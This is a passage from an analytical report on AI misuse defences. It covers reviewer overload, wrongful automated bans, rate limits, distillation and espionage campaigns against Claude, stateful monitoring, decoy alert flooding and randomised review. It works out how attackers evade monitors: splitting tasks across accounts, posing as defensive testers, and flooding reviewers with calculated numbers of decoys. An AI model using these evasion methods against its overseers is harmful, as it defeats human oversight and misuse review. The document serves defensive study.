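Case counts show how much work reviewers leave undone, but not whether the reviews they complete get worse. The closest evidence on time pressure comes from patent offices. Research that Naito cites found that when a promotion reduces the hours an examiner has for each application, the examiner searches less and approves more patents, and the approved patents are less likely to be valid. Hurried examiners therefore err towards approval. In misuse review, the direction of error probably depends on which decision takes less effort. If closing a case takes one click and a ban requires a written explanation, hurried reviewers will tend to leave harmful accounts open.

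Naito also cites evidence that when errors are rare, people check less and miss a larger share of them. Psychologists call this tendency to miss rare targets the prevalence effect. During the surge at the invented service, the share of flags that are correct rises from 16% to 80%, so reviewers might get better at recognising ordinary violations. But if ten flags a day concern weapons both before and during the surge, they fall from one in about 600 flags to one in about 2,500, and a reviewer who has just confirmed a long run of minor violations may be more likely to mistake a weapons case for another minor one. Nobody seems to have tested this on people who review AI conversations.

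Alert fatigue is a related problem, in which people who see many useless alarms start paying less attention to all of them. Axelsson's industrial operators are one example, and the CyberTipline interviews contain hints of it too. One local officer called 90% of his reports "garbage", even though his task force had already chosen which ones to send him. These complaints show that bad reports waste time and annoy people, but finding out whether officers also judge the good reports less accurately as a result would require giving them cases with known answers.

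A manager might not notice a decline in accuracy. If reviewers handle *V* items, a share *p* of which contain a problem, and they detect a share *d* of the problems, then:

problems found = V × p × d

problems missed = V × p × (1 − d)

Suppose a team reviews 1,000 items, 10% of them harmful, and catches 90% of the harmful ones. It finds 90 and misses 10. If the number of items doubles and rushing lowers the detection rate to 60%, the team finds 120 and misses 80. Its count of harmful items found rises by a third even though it misses eight times as many.

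### Wrongful bans

Handing decisions to software avoids tired reviewers and long queues, but people it wrongly punishes still need a way to reach a human. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, announced in March 2026 that it would give AI more power to judge which accounts break its rules and to handle appeals. Months later it laid off thousands of staff, including people who did that work. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) describes a New York Times investigation into what followed.

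Camille Hanson and her husband ran an English-teaching business with nearly a million followers on Facebook and Instagram. Meta flagged her accounts for deletion, alleging fraud, then rejected her appeal a week later and told her she could not request another review. Athenia Rodney, who runs a community group in New York, lost her accounts for alleged child exploitation material after hackers took them over. She sent identity documents, complained to a federal regulator and wrote to Meta employees on LinkedIn, but nothing worked until a newspaper intervened. More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let humans review appeals.

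Meta replied that its new tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and catch 10% more violations, and that its older tools had banned all five accounts the newspaper raised. If the older tools did make those bans, the cases are poor evidence that the new AI is less accurate than people. But Meta's figures don't settle the matter either. "13% fewer" may refer to the error rate, in which case the total number of mistakes would still rise if automation led Meta to make over 15% more decisions. The figure may also combine wrongful bans with missed violations, which harm different people. The petition doesn't show how many bans were wrongful, since signing it doesn't mean that Meta wrongly banned the signer.

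The stories are stronger evidence about appeals than about bans. Any system that bans accounts at this scale will make mistakes, and YouTube accepted this in 2019 when it removed videos without review. Its remedy was to let users appeal, and it still promises that a person will review appeals. An automated appeal process may repeat the original error, particularly if it relies on the same information, such as posts that a hacker made. Automating account support also has risks. In May 2026, hackers used Meta's customer-service chatbot against 34,000 Instagram accounts. York and McSherry (2026) recall in *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, was already arguing for transparency and easy appeals when platforms turned to automated moderation early in the pandemic.

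Having people review only appeals takes far fewer reviewers than having them review every case. Suppose the invented service suspended the accounts behind the 17,400 flags a day that its reviewers couldn't reach in the surge, and about 3,500 of those suspensions were mistakes. If everyone wrongly suspended appealed, along with one in ten of the others, the service would receive about 4,900 appeals a day. It would need 41 more reviewers to handle them, compared with 145 to examine all those flags before suspending anyone. This approach depends on users knowing how to appeal and on the suspension doing little lasting damage while they wait. Even a week may be too long for a family whose income comes from the account.

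## Do rate limits and bans stop an actor with many accounts?

How much rate limits and bans protect against misuse depends mostly on how hard it is to get another account. Someone with thousands of accounts may barely notice losing one, even though a ban can be disastrous for a family that runs its business through a single account.

### What a rate limit buys

A rate limit only slows attempts down. It doesn't depend on what a request contains, so each request it allows is as likely to get past the other safeguards as it would be without the limit.

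Suppose each attempt at a harmful request has an independent 0.1% chance of leaking. By the formula for repeated attempts, it takes about 693 attempts to have an even chance of at least one leak:

1 − 0.999^693 ≈ 0.5

A script that sends two requests a second makes 693 attempts in under six minutes. If the account can send only 100 requests a day, the same search takes a week. That delay gives the other layers more time to catch it. At the invented service, reviewers take an average of 20 minutes to open a flag on a normal day, so without a limit the script would probably finish before anyone opened its first flag.

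But someone with seven accounts can make all 693 attempts in a day without exceeding the limit on any of them. Cutting the limit to 20 requests a day would raise the number of accounts needed to 35, but it would also drive away customers, since a programmer working with an AI agent can easily generate hundreds of requests in an afternoon. A better compromise is to start new accounts on a low limit and raise it as they build a history, so that replacing a banned account takes time.

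### What a ban is worth

If the provider bans an account after 20 flags and its safeguards flag every failed attempt, each account lasts about 20 attempts, and 693 attempts use up about 35 accounts. The ban adds the price of those accounts to the attack, which is $35 at $1 each or $700 at $20 each. If every account needs a different verified person behind it, the attacker has to recruit or impersonate 35 people, which is much harder than paying $700.

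More generally, if *p* is the leak rate per attempt, *k* is the number of flags that trigger a ban and *q* is the share of failed attempts that get flagged:

accounts needed for an even chance ≈ 0.693 × q / (p × k)

The number of accounts an actor needs depends on the share *q*, which is easy to overlook. If the model declines nine out of ten harmful requests but the system doesn't record those refusals against the account, each account lasts for 200 attempts instead of 20, and four accounts are enough.

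Lowering *k* makes bans stricter but also bans more innocent customers. With a threshold of five flags, the attacker would need 139 accounts. But at a false positive rate of 0.05%, a harmless customer who sends 10,000 requests a year would collect about five false flags in that time. If those flags fell at random, more than half of such customers would lose their accounts within a year. With a threshold of 20, fewer than one in a million would. But a chemist collects far more false flags than a novelist, so even a threshold of 20 would ban some harmless customers.

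Bans also work mainly while someone is still searching for a way past the safeguards. Once they have a universal jailbreak that the classifiers don't recognise, their requests stop producing flags, so a ban that depends on counting flags may never happen.

### Making accounts harder to replace

Asking for a payment card or an identity document raises the price of an account and leaves evidence that can link accounts to each other. If 35 accounts share one card, the provider can close them together.

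Checking everyone's identity would put off many ordinary customers. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a threat report published in September, the company can instead require verification when its systems detect signs of abuse, such as unauthorised resale of Claude, and it bans accounts that fail. Most customers avoid the check, but it can only stop people whose activity has already looked suspicious.

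The same report describes networks of accounts that rely on false identities, stolen payment cards and stolen API keys (codes that let software use an account). Stolen keys are especially hard for a provider to handle because the account belongs to a genuine customer who has passed every check, and closing it punishes the victim. In one case, criminals used a stolen key to an AI service for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

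Trusted-access programmes, like OpenAI's for vetted biology and security researchers, give legitimate experts a separate route, so the provider can block more aggressively on ordinary accounts. If this cut the leak rate in the example from 0.1% to 0.01%, the attacker would need about 347 accounts instead of 35. The provider can also monitor vetted users closely because there are few of them.

Giving accounts special privileges makes them more valuable to fraudsters. In February 2026, Anthropic tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which it said people exploited most often to set up fraudulent accounts.

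### The distillation campaigns

The largest public test of these defences is the mass copying of Claude, which Anthropic calls illicit distillation. (Companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions.)

Of the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic disclosed in February, it attributed more than 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Fortune (2026) reported the figures as allegations by Anthropic, which competes with all three companies and used the post disclosing the figures to argue for export controls on chips.

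Individual prompts could look ordinary, such as one that asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning. Anthropic became suspicious when variations of such a prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill. The accounts it attributed to DeepSeek had identical usage patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. In other cases, the evidence included IP addresses, request metadata and reports from other companies that had noticed the same actors.

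The September report covers newer campaigns, which Anthropic attributes to seven Chinese AI developers. It gives enough detail about four of them to estimate how heavily each account was used.

| Company, according to Anthropic | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Accounts | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Busiest day | Nearly 3 million | More than 3,500 | About 850 |
| Zhipu | 10 days in June | 770,609 | 273 | About 280 |
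| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | More than 400,000 | More than 1,500 | About 13 |
| Moonshot AI | 10 days | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | About 6 |

These averages are rough because traffic is rarely spread evenly over accounts. Still, a daily limit would have to be five requests or fewer to slow the average account in the Moonshot case. The content of those requests wouldn't have looked odd either, because many came from ordinary people. Anthropic says Moonshot secretly forwarded its own customers' questions to Claude, returned Claude's answers as if they came from Moonshot's model, and saved some of the exchanges for training.

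Bans slowed these campaigns at best. Alibaba had two main pools of accounts, and after Anthropic banned the first, which had nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to the second. Between May and July, Anthropic observed more than 151 million exchanges that it attributes to Alibaba alone, over nine times the total it had disclosed in February. Better detection may explain some of the increase, but there is little sign that the first round of bans discouraged anyone.

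Anthropic now tries to trace suspicious accounts to an organisation and act against them together, because a group can replace accounts that are banned one at a time. But finding all the accounts takes time, and at Alibaba's peak, each day of waiting would have allowed almost 3 million more exchanges.

Some safeguards act on each request, so they work equally well against one account or 5,000. Claude now summarises its internal reasoning before it responds, which makes the transcripts less useful for training another model. Anthropic also reports that the safeguards on its Fable model spoiled Zhipu's attempts to copy the model's cybersecurity skills, and that Zhipu gave up. Zhipu's staff then switched to an older Claude model and another American company's model, which they judged to have weaker safeguards. Safeguards of this kind may therefore only shift the copying to other models.

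Distillation is unusually easy to notice because it takes hundreds of thousands of exchanges or more, and a provider that stops a campaign halfway still prevents much of the copying. Someone who needs only a few hundred answers to make a weapon is harder to notice, and stopping them halfway prevents less of the harm.

### An espionage campaign

A smaller operation can do serious damage before anyone stops it. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes GTG-1002, a group the company believes was sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to attack about 30 organisations and broke into a handful of them. Claude carried out an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

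The attackers told Claude that they were doing defensive security testing, and their software divided the operation into technical tasks that each appeared legitimate. Individual requests therefore gave Claude little reason to refuse and contained little evidence of misuse for a single-request check to detect. Anthropic eventually detected the operation in mid-September 2025 because the activity was sustained. It then spent ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts as it identified them.

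Those ten days cover only the investigation. Anthropic doesn't say when the campaign began, so outsiders can't calculate how long detection took. The campaign had gone on long enough for the group to launch attacks on several targets at once.

Anthropic first reported thousands of requests per second, then corrected this to thousands of requests at the peak, often several per second. No human hacker could type that fast, so the speed is good evidence of automation. It's weaker evidence of wrongdoing, because legitimate programming agents work at similar speeds. At three requests a second, 5,000 requests take less than half an hour, which would be negligible traffic next to any of the distillation campaigns.

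### Monitoring one user over time

Both cases show why a provider needs stateful monitoring as well as checks on single requests. Until recently, there were few measurements of how well stateful monitoring works.

In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) tested detectors on harmful biology questions split into smaller, innocent-looking ones. They measured detectors by AUC, the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen harmful case higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector gets 1. Llama Guard, an open classifier that judged each prompt separately, scored 0.60 on the split questions. Training it on similar examples raised its score to 0.76.

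The researchers then added a memory to the monitor, which kept up to 30 of the most suspicious prompts from each user's history of 10 to 400. A language model read these prompts together to decide whether the user was harmful. This raised the trained Llama Guard's score only from 0.76 to 0.79. A larger general-purpose model, Llama-3-70B, improved from 0.71 to 0.86, probably because it reasoned better about how the prompts fitted together. The results got worse when harmless requests made up more of a user's history, and false positives rose substantially for every classifier tested.

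*Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) keeps a checklist for each user instead of a set of prompts. Experts list the components that an attack requires. A phishing attack, for example, might need a form that captures passwords, an email template and hosting instructions. After each session, a model reads only the AI's output and ticks off any components that appear in it. The ticks are permanent, even if later sessions are harmless. The system flags the user once they have collected a large enough share of any one attack's components.

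On 336 test scenarios, this checklist method caught 75.0% of attacks. Judging each session separately caught 44.6%, and giving a model the user's 20 most suspicious messages caught 72.0%. Most of the improvement therefore came from looking across sessions, and the checklist added only three percentage points. But when one session's messages appeared 25 times in the history, the checklist still caught 66% of attacks, compared with 43% for the message-based method.

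About 95% of the checklist's flags were correct, but the test set contained a far higher share of attacks than real traffic would. If half the scenarios were harmless, the false positive rate was nearly 4%. At that rate, on a service where one user in 1,000 was assembling an attack, only about 2% of flags would be correct. The method also can't detect an attack that no expert has put on the list, and the tests covered only phishing and one kind of incendiary device.

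Both of these monitors depend on the provider being able to trace all of someone's requests to one user. If that person divides the work among 35 accounts, each account's history may again look harmless. Isak and Dressman suggest linking activity by payment method, device or network address instead of user ID, but they haven't tested this. Such links can also group unrelated people, such as the thousands of students who may share a university's network address.

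### Monitoring across accounts

A monitor can look for related requests without knowing who sent them. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues built one that does this as requests arrive (*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, 2026).

An ordinary monitor first gives each request a suspicion score. The system then converts the request into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, and assigns it to a cluster of similar requests from all users. If the request scores highly, or its cluster contains enough moderately suspicious requests from different sessions, a language model reviews it alongside the most suspicious related requests and decides whether to refuse it. Comparing each request with a limited number of clusters takes much less computation than comparing it with every earlier conversation. There was almost no extra delay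 for about 99% of traffic.

The researchers hid simulated cyberattacks, each divided among several accounts, in a stream of harmless conversations.

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks detected | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | One conversation at a time | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Across accounts | 81.1% to 87.2% | 2.35% to 3.09% |
| 100 | One conversation at a time | 55% | 1.47% |
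| 100 | Across accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% |

The monitor also detected attacks about 30% earlier, but its false positive rates are too high for a system that refuses requests outright. At a service with a million harmless conversations a day, refusing 1.47% would interrupt 14,700 of them. The monitor would be more useful for choosing which groups of accounts to investigate.

Harmful requests were also far more common in these tests than they usually are, and the monitor's advantage shrank as harmless traffic grew. The invented service normally receives one harmful request in 10,000. During the twentyfold surge, the ratio rises to about one in 500, so this kind of monitoring might work better then than on a normal day.

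An attack counted as "detected" if the monitor refused at least one of its harmful requests, even if the others had already succeeded. The provider would still have to find and close the remaining accounts.

Six red-teamers then spent two months attacking the monitor with full knowledge of how it worked, using 1,159 user IDs. They found that it sometimes split one attack across neighbouring clusters, which delayed detection, and that old suspicious material could linger and cause false positives. Brown and colleagues changed the design to reduce both problems. They also found that the monitor caught ordinary jailbreaks, because people reused variations of the same attempt even after switching accounts. It flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up across sessions, but a longer history within one conversation soon stopped improving detection.

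### Does heavy use expose the user?

According to one optimistic argument, a provider can prevent catastrophic misuse even if its models are easy to trick. This relies on an assumption OpenAI also makes about biology, that a serious project needs many answers from the model. If so, each request gives the provider another chance to notice the misuse, and noticing once is enough to cut off the user's access and perhaps involve the police.

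Suppose reviewers can examine only the most suspicious 0.1% of requests, and this catches 5% of the harmful ones. Someone who needs 100 answers has a 0.95^100, or 0.6%, chance of getting them all before being caught, so the review would stop more than 99% of such projects even though it misses 95% of harmful requests.

Someone with spare accounts can continue after being caught, contrary to the assumption above. If each ban closes only one account, a person who keeps replacing accounts gets the 100 answers after using about six accounts on average. The outcome therefore depends on how likely the provider is to find all the other accounts after catching one. The table below assumes that the person can keep replacing accounts until the provider finds the whole group.

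| Chance that a caught account exposes the whole group | Chance of getting all 100 answers |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 20% | 35% |
| 50% | 7% |
| 100% | 0.6% |

Even fairly unreliable linking of accounts helps a lot, because each ban gives the provider another chance to discover the group. But the calculation assumes that these chances are independent. If someone has a method that always gets past the monitor, sending 100 requests doesn't give the provider 100 chances to notice.

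The real cases support the first half of the argument, since heavy use exposed the distillers and sustained activity exposed GTG-1002. But the cases are a biased sample, because Anthropic can't report campaigns it never noticed. Their volumes were also very different from 100 requests, so they are weak evidence about whether a provider would notice a small project in time.

The second half, that exposure stops the user, is weaker. Alibaba had another pool of accounts ready. GTG-1002 lost its accounts, but it had reportedly already broken into some of its targets, and a ban doesn't recover stolen data. The threat of prosecution may deter a lone criminal but probably has little effect on a foreign intelligence service or a large company in another country.

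The number of banned accounts doesn't show whether bans stop an actor with many accounts. Anthropic based one study of cyber misuse on 832 accounts it banned between March 2025 and March 2026. Those accounts could belong to hundreds of separate people or a few persistent groups. Alibaba's first pool of accounts alone was about six times as large.

The argument is most convincing for a specialised biology service that verifies every user. To replace an account, a user would need another credible identity, and the provider could examine a larger share of the traffic. It could also tighten its checks or suspend the service if it discovered several serious attempts at misuse. On a general chatbot that anyone can join with an email address, the same monitoring would mostly affect how many accounts a persistent person has to buy.

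## Can decoys hide a harmful request from reviewers?

A decoy is a request that someone sends to draw attention or review time away from another request. False alarms can use up reviewers' time so that nobody opens the flag that matters, a tactic that network security specialists call alert flooding. Ordinary or plausible activity can also provide cover, so that a reviewer who opens the record sees nothing clearly wrong. Extra reviewers help against flooding but do little about cover.

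### Using up the reviewers' time

On a normal day, the 60 reviewers at the hypothetical service receive 5,980 flags and can examine 7,200, so they review every flag. Suppose an actor adds 50,000 decoys, the safeguards flag all of them, and the reviewers choose at random which flags to open. The share of flags they review falls from 100% to about 13%.

An actor with only one flagged harmful request would probably escape notice. With five, there is about an even chance that a reviewer opens at least one. Tong, Laszka and colleagues (2019), in *Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack*, give the chance that random selection misses every alert from an attack:

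chance of missing all = C(N − S, r) / C(N, r)

*N* is the total number of alerts, *S* is the number the attack caused, *r* is the number reviewers open, and C(n, r) is the number of ways to choose *r* items from *n*. With *N* = 55,980, *S* = 5 and *r* = 7,200, the answer is almost exactly 0.5.

Each flagged harmful request gives reviewers another chance to catch the actor, so decoys are much more useful to someone who needs a few requests than to someone who needs many. With 20 flagged harmful requests, reviewers would open at least one 94% of the time. An actor with only five would need about 339,000 decoys a day to cut that chance to 10%.

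Like any backlog at this service, a flood of decoys keeps accounts open but doesn't release answers to flagged requests. The risk is greater at a provider that answers some flagged requests before reviewing them, because decoys there could hide a harmful answer from reviewers.

Flooding is also easy to notice and expensive. Flags at the service would rise ninefold in a day, and if the service automatically bans accounts after 20 flags, the actor would lose 2,500 accounts daily.

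The calculation assumes that reviewers stay equally careful, but they may not. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, overloaded reviewers skip more of the low- and intermediate-risk drafts. If misuse reviewers did the same, a flood of decoys could hide a moderately suspicious request even if every decoy looked less suspicious than the request.

### Reviewing whole accounts

Most of the dilution disappears if reviewers examine whole accounts and the decoys come from the same account as the harmful requests, because one review then covers all of them. Decoys from other accounts still take up reviewers' time. The table below assumes that the five harmful requests come from one account and that every flag unrelated to the actor belongs to a different account. It also assumes that reviewers choose accounts at random when they can't open them all.

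| Source of the 50,000 decoys | Accounts to review | Chance that reviewers open the account with the harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| The same account | About 6,000 | 100% |
| 2,500 other accounts | About 8,500 | 85% |
| 50,000 other accounts | About 56,000 | 13% |

If the actor sends decoys from 50,000 other accounts, choosing accounts at random works worse than choosing flags at random, because the actor's five flags give reviewers one chance to pick the right account instead of five. The provider can avoid this by choosing flags at random and then reading the whole account behind each one. The actor also has to get 50,000 accounts, which would cost $50,000 at $1 each, and the provider may be able to link them.

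A reviewer who opens the right account may still miss five harmful requests among 50,005 flags. This hardly matters if the decoys look harmful too, since the reviewer then has ample reason to close the account. But if the first few dozen flags are harmless, the reviewer may blame an oversensitive classifier. A summary of the account's most serious activity makes this mistake less likely. In its study of cyber misuse, Anthropic wrote a summary for each banned account.

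### Alert floods in network security

By the early 2000s, people who defended computer networks knew that an attacker could set off alarms on purpose. *Data Reduction in Intrusion Alert Correlation* (2008) cites a 1998 paper on defeating detection systems and work from 2002 on linking related alerts. In *Strategic Alert Throttling for Intrusion Detection Systems*, Tedesco and Aickelin (2008) describe attackers who hide malicious activity in a flood of false alerts that they trigger themselves. They consider such floods very hard to stop completely, so they aim to make them take too many resources to be practical.

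The method in *Adaptive Alert Throttling for Intrusion Detection Systems* (2013) starts with a token bucket, a simple way to limit a rate. The system adds one token a second to a bucket that holds up to ten, and each alert uses one token to get through. A full bucket lets through a burst of ten alerts, while a long flood is limited to about one a second. The paper calls these settings "rather arbitrary" and acknowledges that throttling reduces false alarms but increases missed attacks.

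A throttle that discards alerts blindly could discard the real one, so Tedesco and Aickelin add a map of how the steps of known attacks fit together. The system keeps alerts that are important to such a sequence. *Data Reduction in Intrusion Alert Correlation* concludes that this combination can drastically reduce the effects of a flood but can't eliminate them. It doesn't settle how to handle alerts that match nothing on the map, and a new kind of attack could well produce such alerts.

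An AI provider could throttle its review queue in a similar way, with the advantage that it can still block every flagged request while limiting how many near-copies go to a person. Clustering similar requests, as Brown and colleagues' monitor does, would help find the copies. But a harmful request that resembles the decoys might land in the same cluster, so reviewers would still need to open a few requests from each cluster at random.

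There seems to be no well-documented public case of anyone deliberately flooding an AI provider's reviewers. The closest known case is the distillation network that used ordinary customers' requests as cover for its own. The lack of cases is weak evidence that flooding doesn't happen, because providers publish almost nothing about their review queues, and staff could mistake a flood for a classifier fault.

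Attackers may not need decoys when ordinary false alarms are plentiful. In *Don’t Bury your Head in Warnings*, Schlenker, Xu and colleagues write that detection systems raised alarms during the 2013 attack on the US retailer Target, but staff missed them among the other alerts. They also report that the US Air Force's networks generate millions of alerts a day. After automatic screening, thousands still need investigation, and a large fraction of those are false.

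### Why reviewers should be unpredictable

Reviewers who can't open every flag usually start with the ones that look most serious, and an attacker may learn that order. In an example from Schlenker and colleagues, an organisation inspects alerts only from its most valuable systems, so an attacker who targets the less valuable ones can escape detection indefinitely.

Game theorists have long studied how to use a limited number of inspections against someone who wants to break the rules. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) lists applications to arms control, tax audits and fare evasion. In *Audit Games* (2013), a defender such as a hospital commits to an audit policy, and an adversary such as an employee learns the policy and responds in the most damaging way. The paper assumes the adversary knows the policy because an audit policy, like a good encryption method, should work even when everyone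 knows it.

Laszka, Vorobeychik and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Alert Prioritization*, applied this idea to alerts. In their model, the defender sorts alerts into types, ranks the types, and investigates them in that order until the budget runs out. An attack has some chance of raising each type of alert, so each ranking gives it a probability of detection, *PD*. If *G* is what the attacker gains from an undetected attack and *K* is the cost of mounting it, then:

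attacker's expected gain = (1 − PD) × G − K

The attacker picks the attack with the highest expected gain. The defender can't know which attack that will be, but it can work out the attacker's best response to any policy. It therefore assigns a probability to each possible ranking of alert types, choosing the probabilities that minimise its loss against that response. Within each type, it can investigate alerts in random order so that the attacker can't benefit from careful timing.

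As a simplified example, suppose a service has 8,000 requests flagged for weapons and 8,000 flagged for malware, and reviewers can open 7,200 in total. A harmful request that nobody opens does 10 units of damage if it involves weapons and 8 if it involves malware. The attacker knows the review policy and can send either kind of request.

| Review policy | Weapons flags opened | Malware flags opened | Expected damage from the attacker's best choice |
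|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons always first | 90% | 0% | 8 (malware) |
| Equal random shares | 45% | 45% | 5.5 (weapons) |
| Weighted random shares | 51% | 39% | 4.9 (either) |

Under the weighted policy, an attacker who knows both percentages still can't find a safer option. The provider can draw the random selection after all the day's flags have arrived, so nobody can know in advance which ones reviewers will open. An attacker can still escape review by chance, and the damage is still well above zero, because randomising does not add reviewers.

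If attackers don't adapt, randomising raises the share of weapons flags that reviewers miss in the example from 10% to 49%. That makes it a bad choice if most people who send weapons requests don't know how the queue works.

Tong and colleagues measured some of these effects in simulations. Their attacker knows the defender's policy, the waiting alerts and the past inspections. A neural network learned the defender's policy by playing against such attackers. One test used recorded network traffic, scaled up so that ordinary users set off about 92,000 false alerts every half hour. In some runs the defender could investigate only 1,000 of them. Measured by expected losses, the learned policy did about 50% better than dividing investigations evenly between alert types. Even division did significantly better than the fixed priorities built into the detection software.

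The learned policy also depended on which alerts were waiting. If an attack sets off several types of alert and one type is currently rare, a defender can catch the attack with little work by checking the rare type. A fixed ranking does not adjust for this. Misjudging the attacker's resources made the policy only about 5% worse.

In a second test, on credit card fraud, the learned policy usually beat the alternatives by at least 25%. Two older game-theoretic methods sometimes did worse than even division because they planned for one period at a time while the attacker adapted over many. But one of them beat the learned policy by 8% to 13% against an attacker who went for the most valuable frauds, so preparing for a very clever attacker can mean doing slightly worse against a simpler one.

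These results support reserving some of a review team's time for randomly chosen flags, but they don't show how much an AI provider should reserve. In both models, false alerts come from normal activity at known rates, so neither model covers an attacker who manufactures decoys. An AI provider also faces many different attackers, and *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) notes that computing the best policy is known to be hard even against two.

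Deterrence may also be weaker for AI misuse. In *Get Your Workload in Order* (2018), which models database audits, the risk of being caught can persuade someone not to break the rules. A hospital employee who could lose their job has more to fear from an audit than an AI user who can replace a banned account for a few dollars.

Reviewers also differ in expertise. *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (2014) allows for human auditors who lack the expertise to check certain targets. This problem is likely to be common when a flag concerns virology. Yet Laszka and colleagues, Tong and colleagues, and *SAC-AP* (2022), a later method for learning review policies, all assume that opening any one of an attack's alerts is enough to catch it. That assumption is reasonable only if the reviewer can recognise an attack on sight.

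### When the record looks innocent

Much of biology is dual-use: the same work could lead to a vaccine or a weapon. Anthropic writes in its September 2026 threat report that sophisticated actors use this to maintain "plausible deniability" about their research. Even the scientists doing the research may not know its purpose. Most of the thousands of researchers employed by Biopreparat, a Soviet weapons programme, thought they were doing basic or defensive work.

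Anthropic searched 30 days of activity associated with adversarial state institutions and found about 35 separate research efforts. It describes most of them as "ordinary civilian science" and says some had notable dual-use potential. Scripps News, carrying a CNN report, overstated the finding by describing the 35 as efforts with potentially concerning activity.

The threat report covers five cases in more detail. In May 2026, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research could make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Such work can help scientists develop vaccines, and the application suggested the researchers were civilians. But they planned to do the work at a military research institute, and this combination led Anthropic to investigate. It found that the request came through a platform serving dozens of life scientists,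 many of them virologists with links to civilian or military institutions.

Another researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about how bird flu adapts to mammals. Anthropic's classifiers confined the work to the company's weakest models, and Anthropic judged that their help was limited and mostly clerical.

In the third case, a reseller used a single account to serve more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. One customer spent about an hour drafting a grant application on how the family of viruses that includes smallpox evades the immune system. The classifiers didn't block this work because it explicitly focused on weakening the virus. Reviewing the whole account would help less than it does against simple decoys, because the reviewer would be reading many people's work as if it came from one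 person.

The other two cases involved venoms and toxins, and the classifier barely interfered with either. Anthropic had designed it to keep novices away from known weapons capable of catastrophe, but these researchers were studying new compounds that might become medicines or poisons.

Ordinary work can also surround harmful work in fields other than biology. Anthropic linked nine accounts to a Russian group that was developing software for a swarm of attack drones, and eight of them contained only ordinary freelance work. The group seems to have taken both civilian and military jobs, so the eight accounts may not have been a disguise.

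Anthropic doesn't assert that any of the scientists intended harm, and nothing in the five cases shows that they did harmless research to hide something else. All of them did get around Anthropic's regional restrictions, and one told Claude to keep the descriptions of a toxin and viral proteins vague in progress reports. But a scientist in a country where Claude isn't available has a reason to hide their location whatever they are working on. Although the cases are good evidence that intent is hard to judge from a record of requests, they do little to show that anyone has used decoys successfully.

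Bayes' theorem helps to explain why reading more of the record may not settle the question. In terms of odds:

odds of misuse after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if misuse ÷ chance of the evidence if innocent)

Suppose the odds that a virologist is working on a weapon are 1 to 999, and a weapons programme is twice as likely as a vaccine laboratory to send a certain request. That request raises the probability that the virologist is working on a weapon only from 0.1% to 0.2%. Stateful monitoring can link a hundred similar requests, but they may add very little evidence if one vaccine project would explain them all.

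Evidence from outside the conversation, such as a verified employer or a laboratory's safety oversight, may be more informative. Anthropic concludes that providers need information about accounts and institutions, and need to retain some data to identify misuse. The platform behind the chikungunya request used a service with "zero data retention", which keeps no record of what users send, so reviewers would have nothing to examine later.

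Anthropic now thinks the only safe way to offer its most advanced biological capabilities is through programmes for trusted users. In The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* (2026), Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense responsible for nuclear, chemical and biological defence, also called for restricting such tools to trusted researchers. Vetting would be of limited use against a programme like Biopreparat, because most of its scientists could have answered questions about their work honestly and still passed.

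## Why would layers fail together?

A scientist who believes that a weapons project is vaccine research could pass an identity check, a classifier and a human reviewer, all because the work looks innocent. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when several layers fail for the same reason. The usual argument for stacking safeguards depends on such failures being rare.

### The multiplication argument

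*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) illustrates the argument with layers that check an AI agent's actions before they run. A set of fixed rules missed 13.4% of the actions it should have blocked, and an AI model acting as a judge missed 10.5%. If their errors are independent, the two together miss only 0.134 × 0.105, or about 1.4%. A third independent layer that misses 10% would reduce this to 0.14%, so a few mediocre layers seem to make an excellent stack.

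Two layers are independent if learning that one missed a request doesn't change the chance that the other missed it. Having separate teams build the layers doesn't guarantee independence.

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact joint leak rate for two layers that judge the same request, whether or not they are independent:

joint leak rate = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

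Here p₁ and p₂ are the leak rates of the two layers, and p₁p₂ is their combined leak rate if they fail independently. ρ (rho) is the correlation between their misses. It is zero if the layers are independent, positive if they tend to miss the same requests, and negative if each tends to catch what the other misses. The square root is the product of the two layers' standard deviations, and it converts the correlation into a share of requests.

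For two layers that each leak 5%, as in the earlier example, the formula gives these results.

| Correlation (ρ) | Joint leak rate | Leaks per 1,000 harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 2 or 3 |
| 0.1 | 0.73% | 7 |
| 0.3 | 1.7% | 17 |
| 1 | 5% | 50 |

A small correlation between layers raises their joint leak rate by a larger factor when the layers are better. Two layers that each leak 1% would together leak 0.01% if they failed independently, but with a correlation of 0.1 they leak 0.11%, which is 11 times as much. For two layers that each leak 5%, the same correlation only about triples the joint rate.

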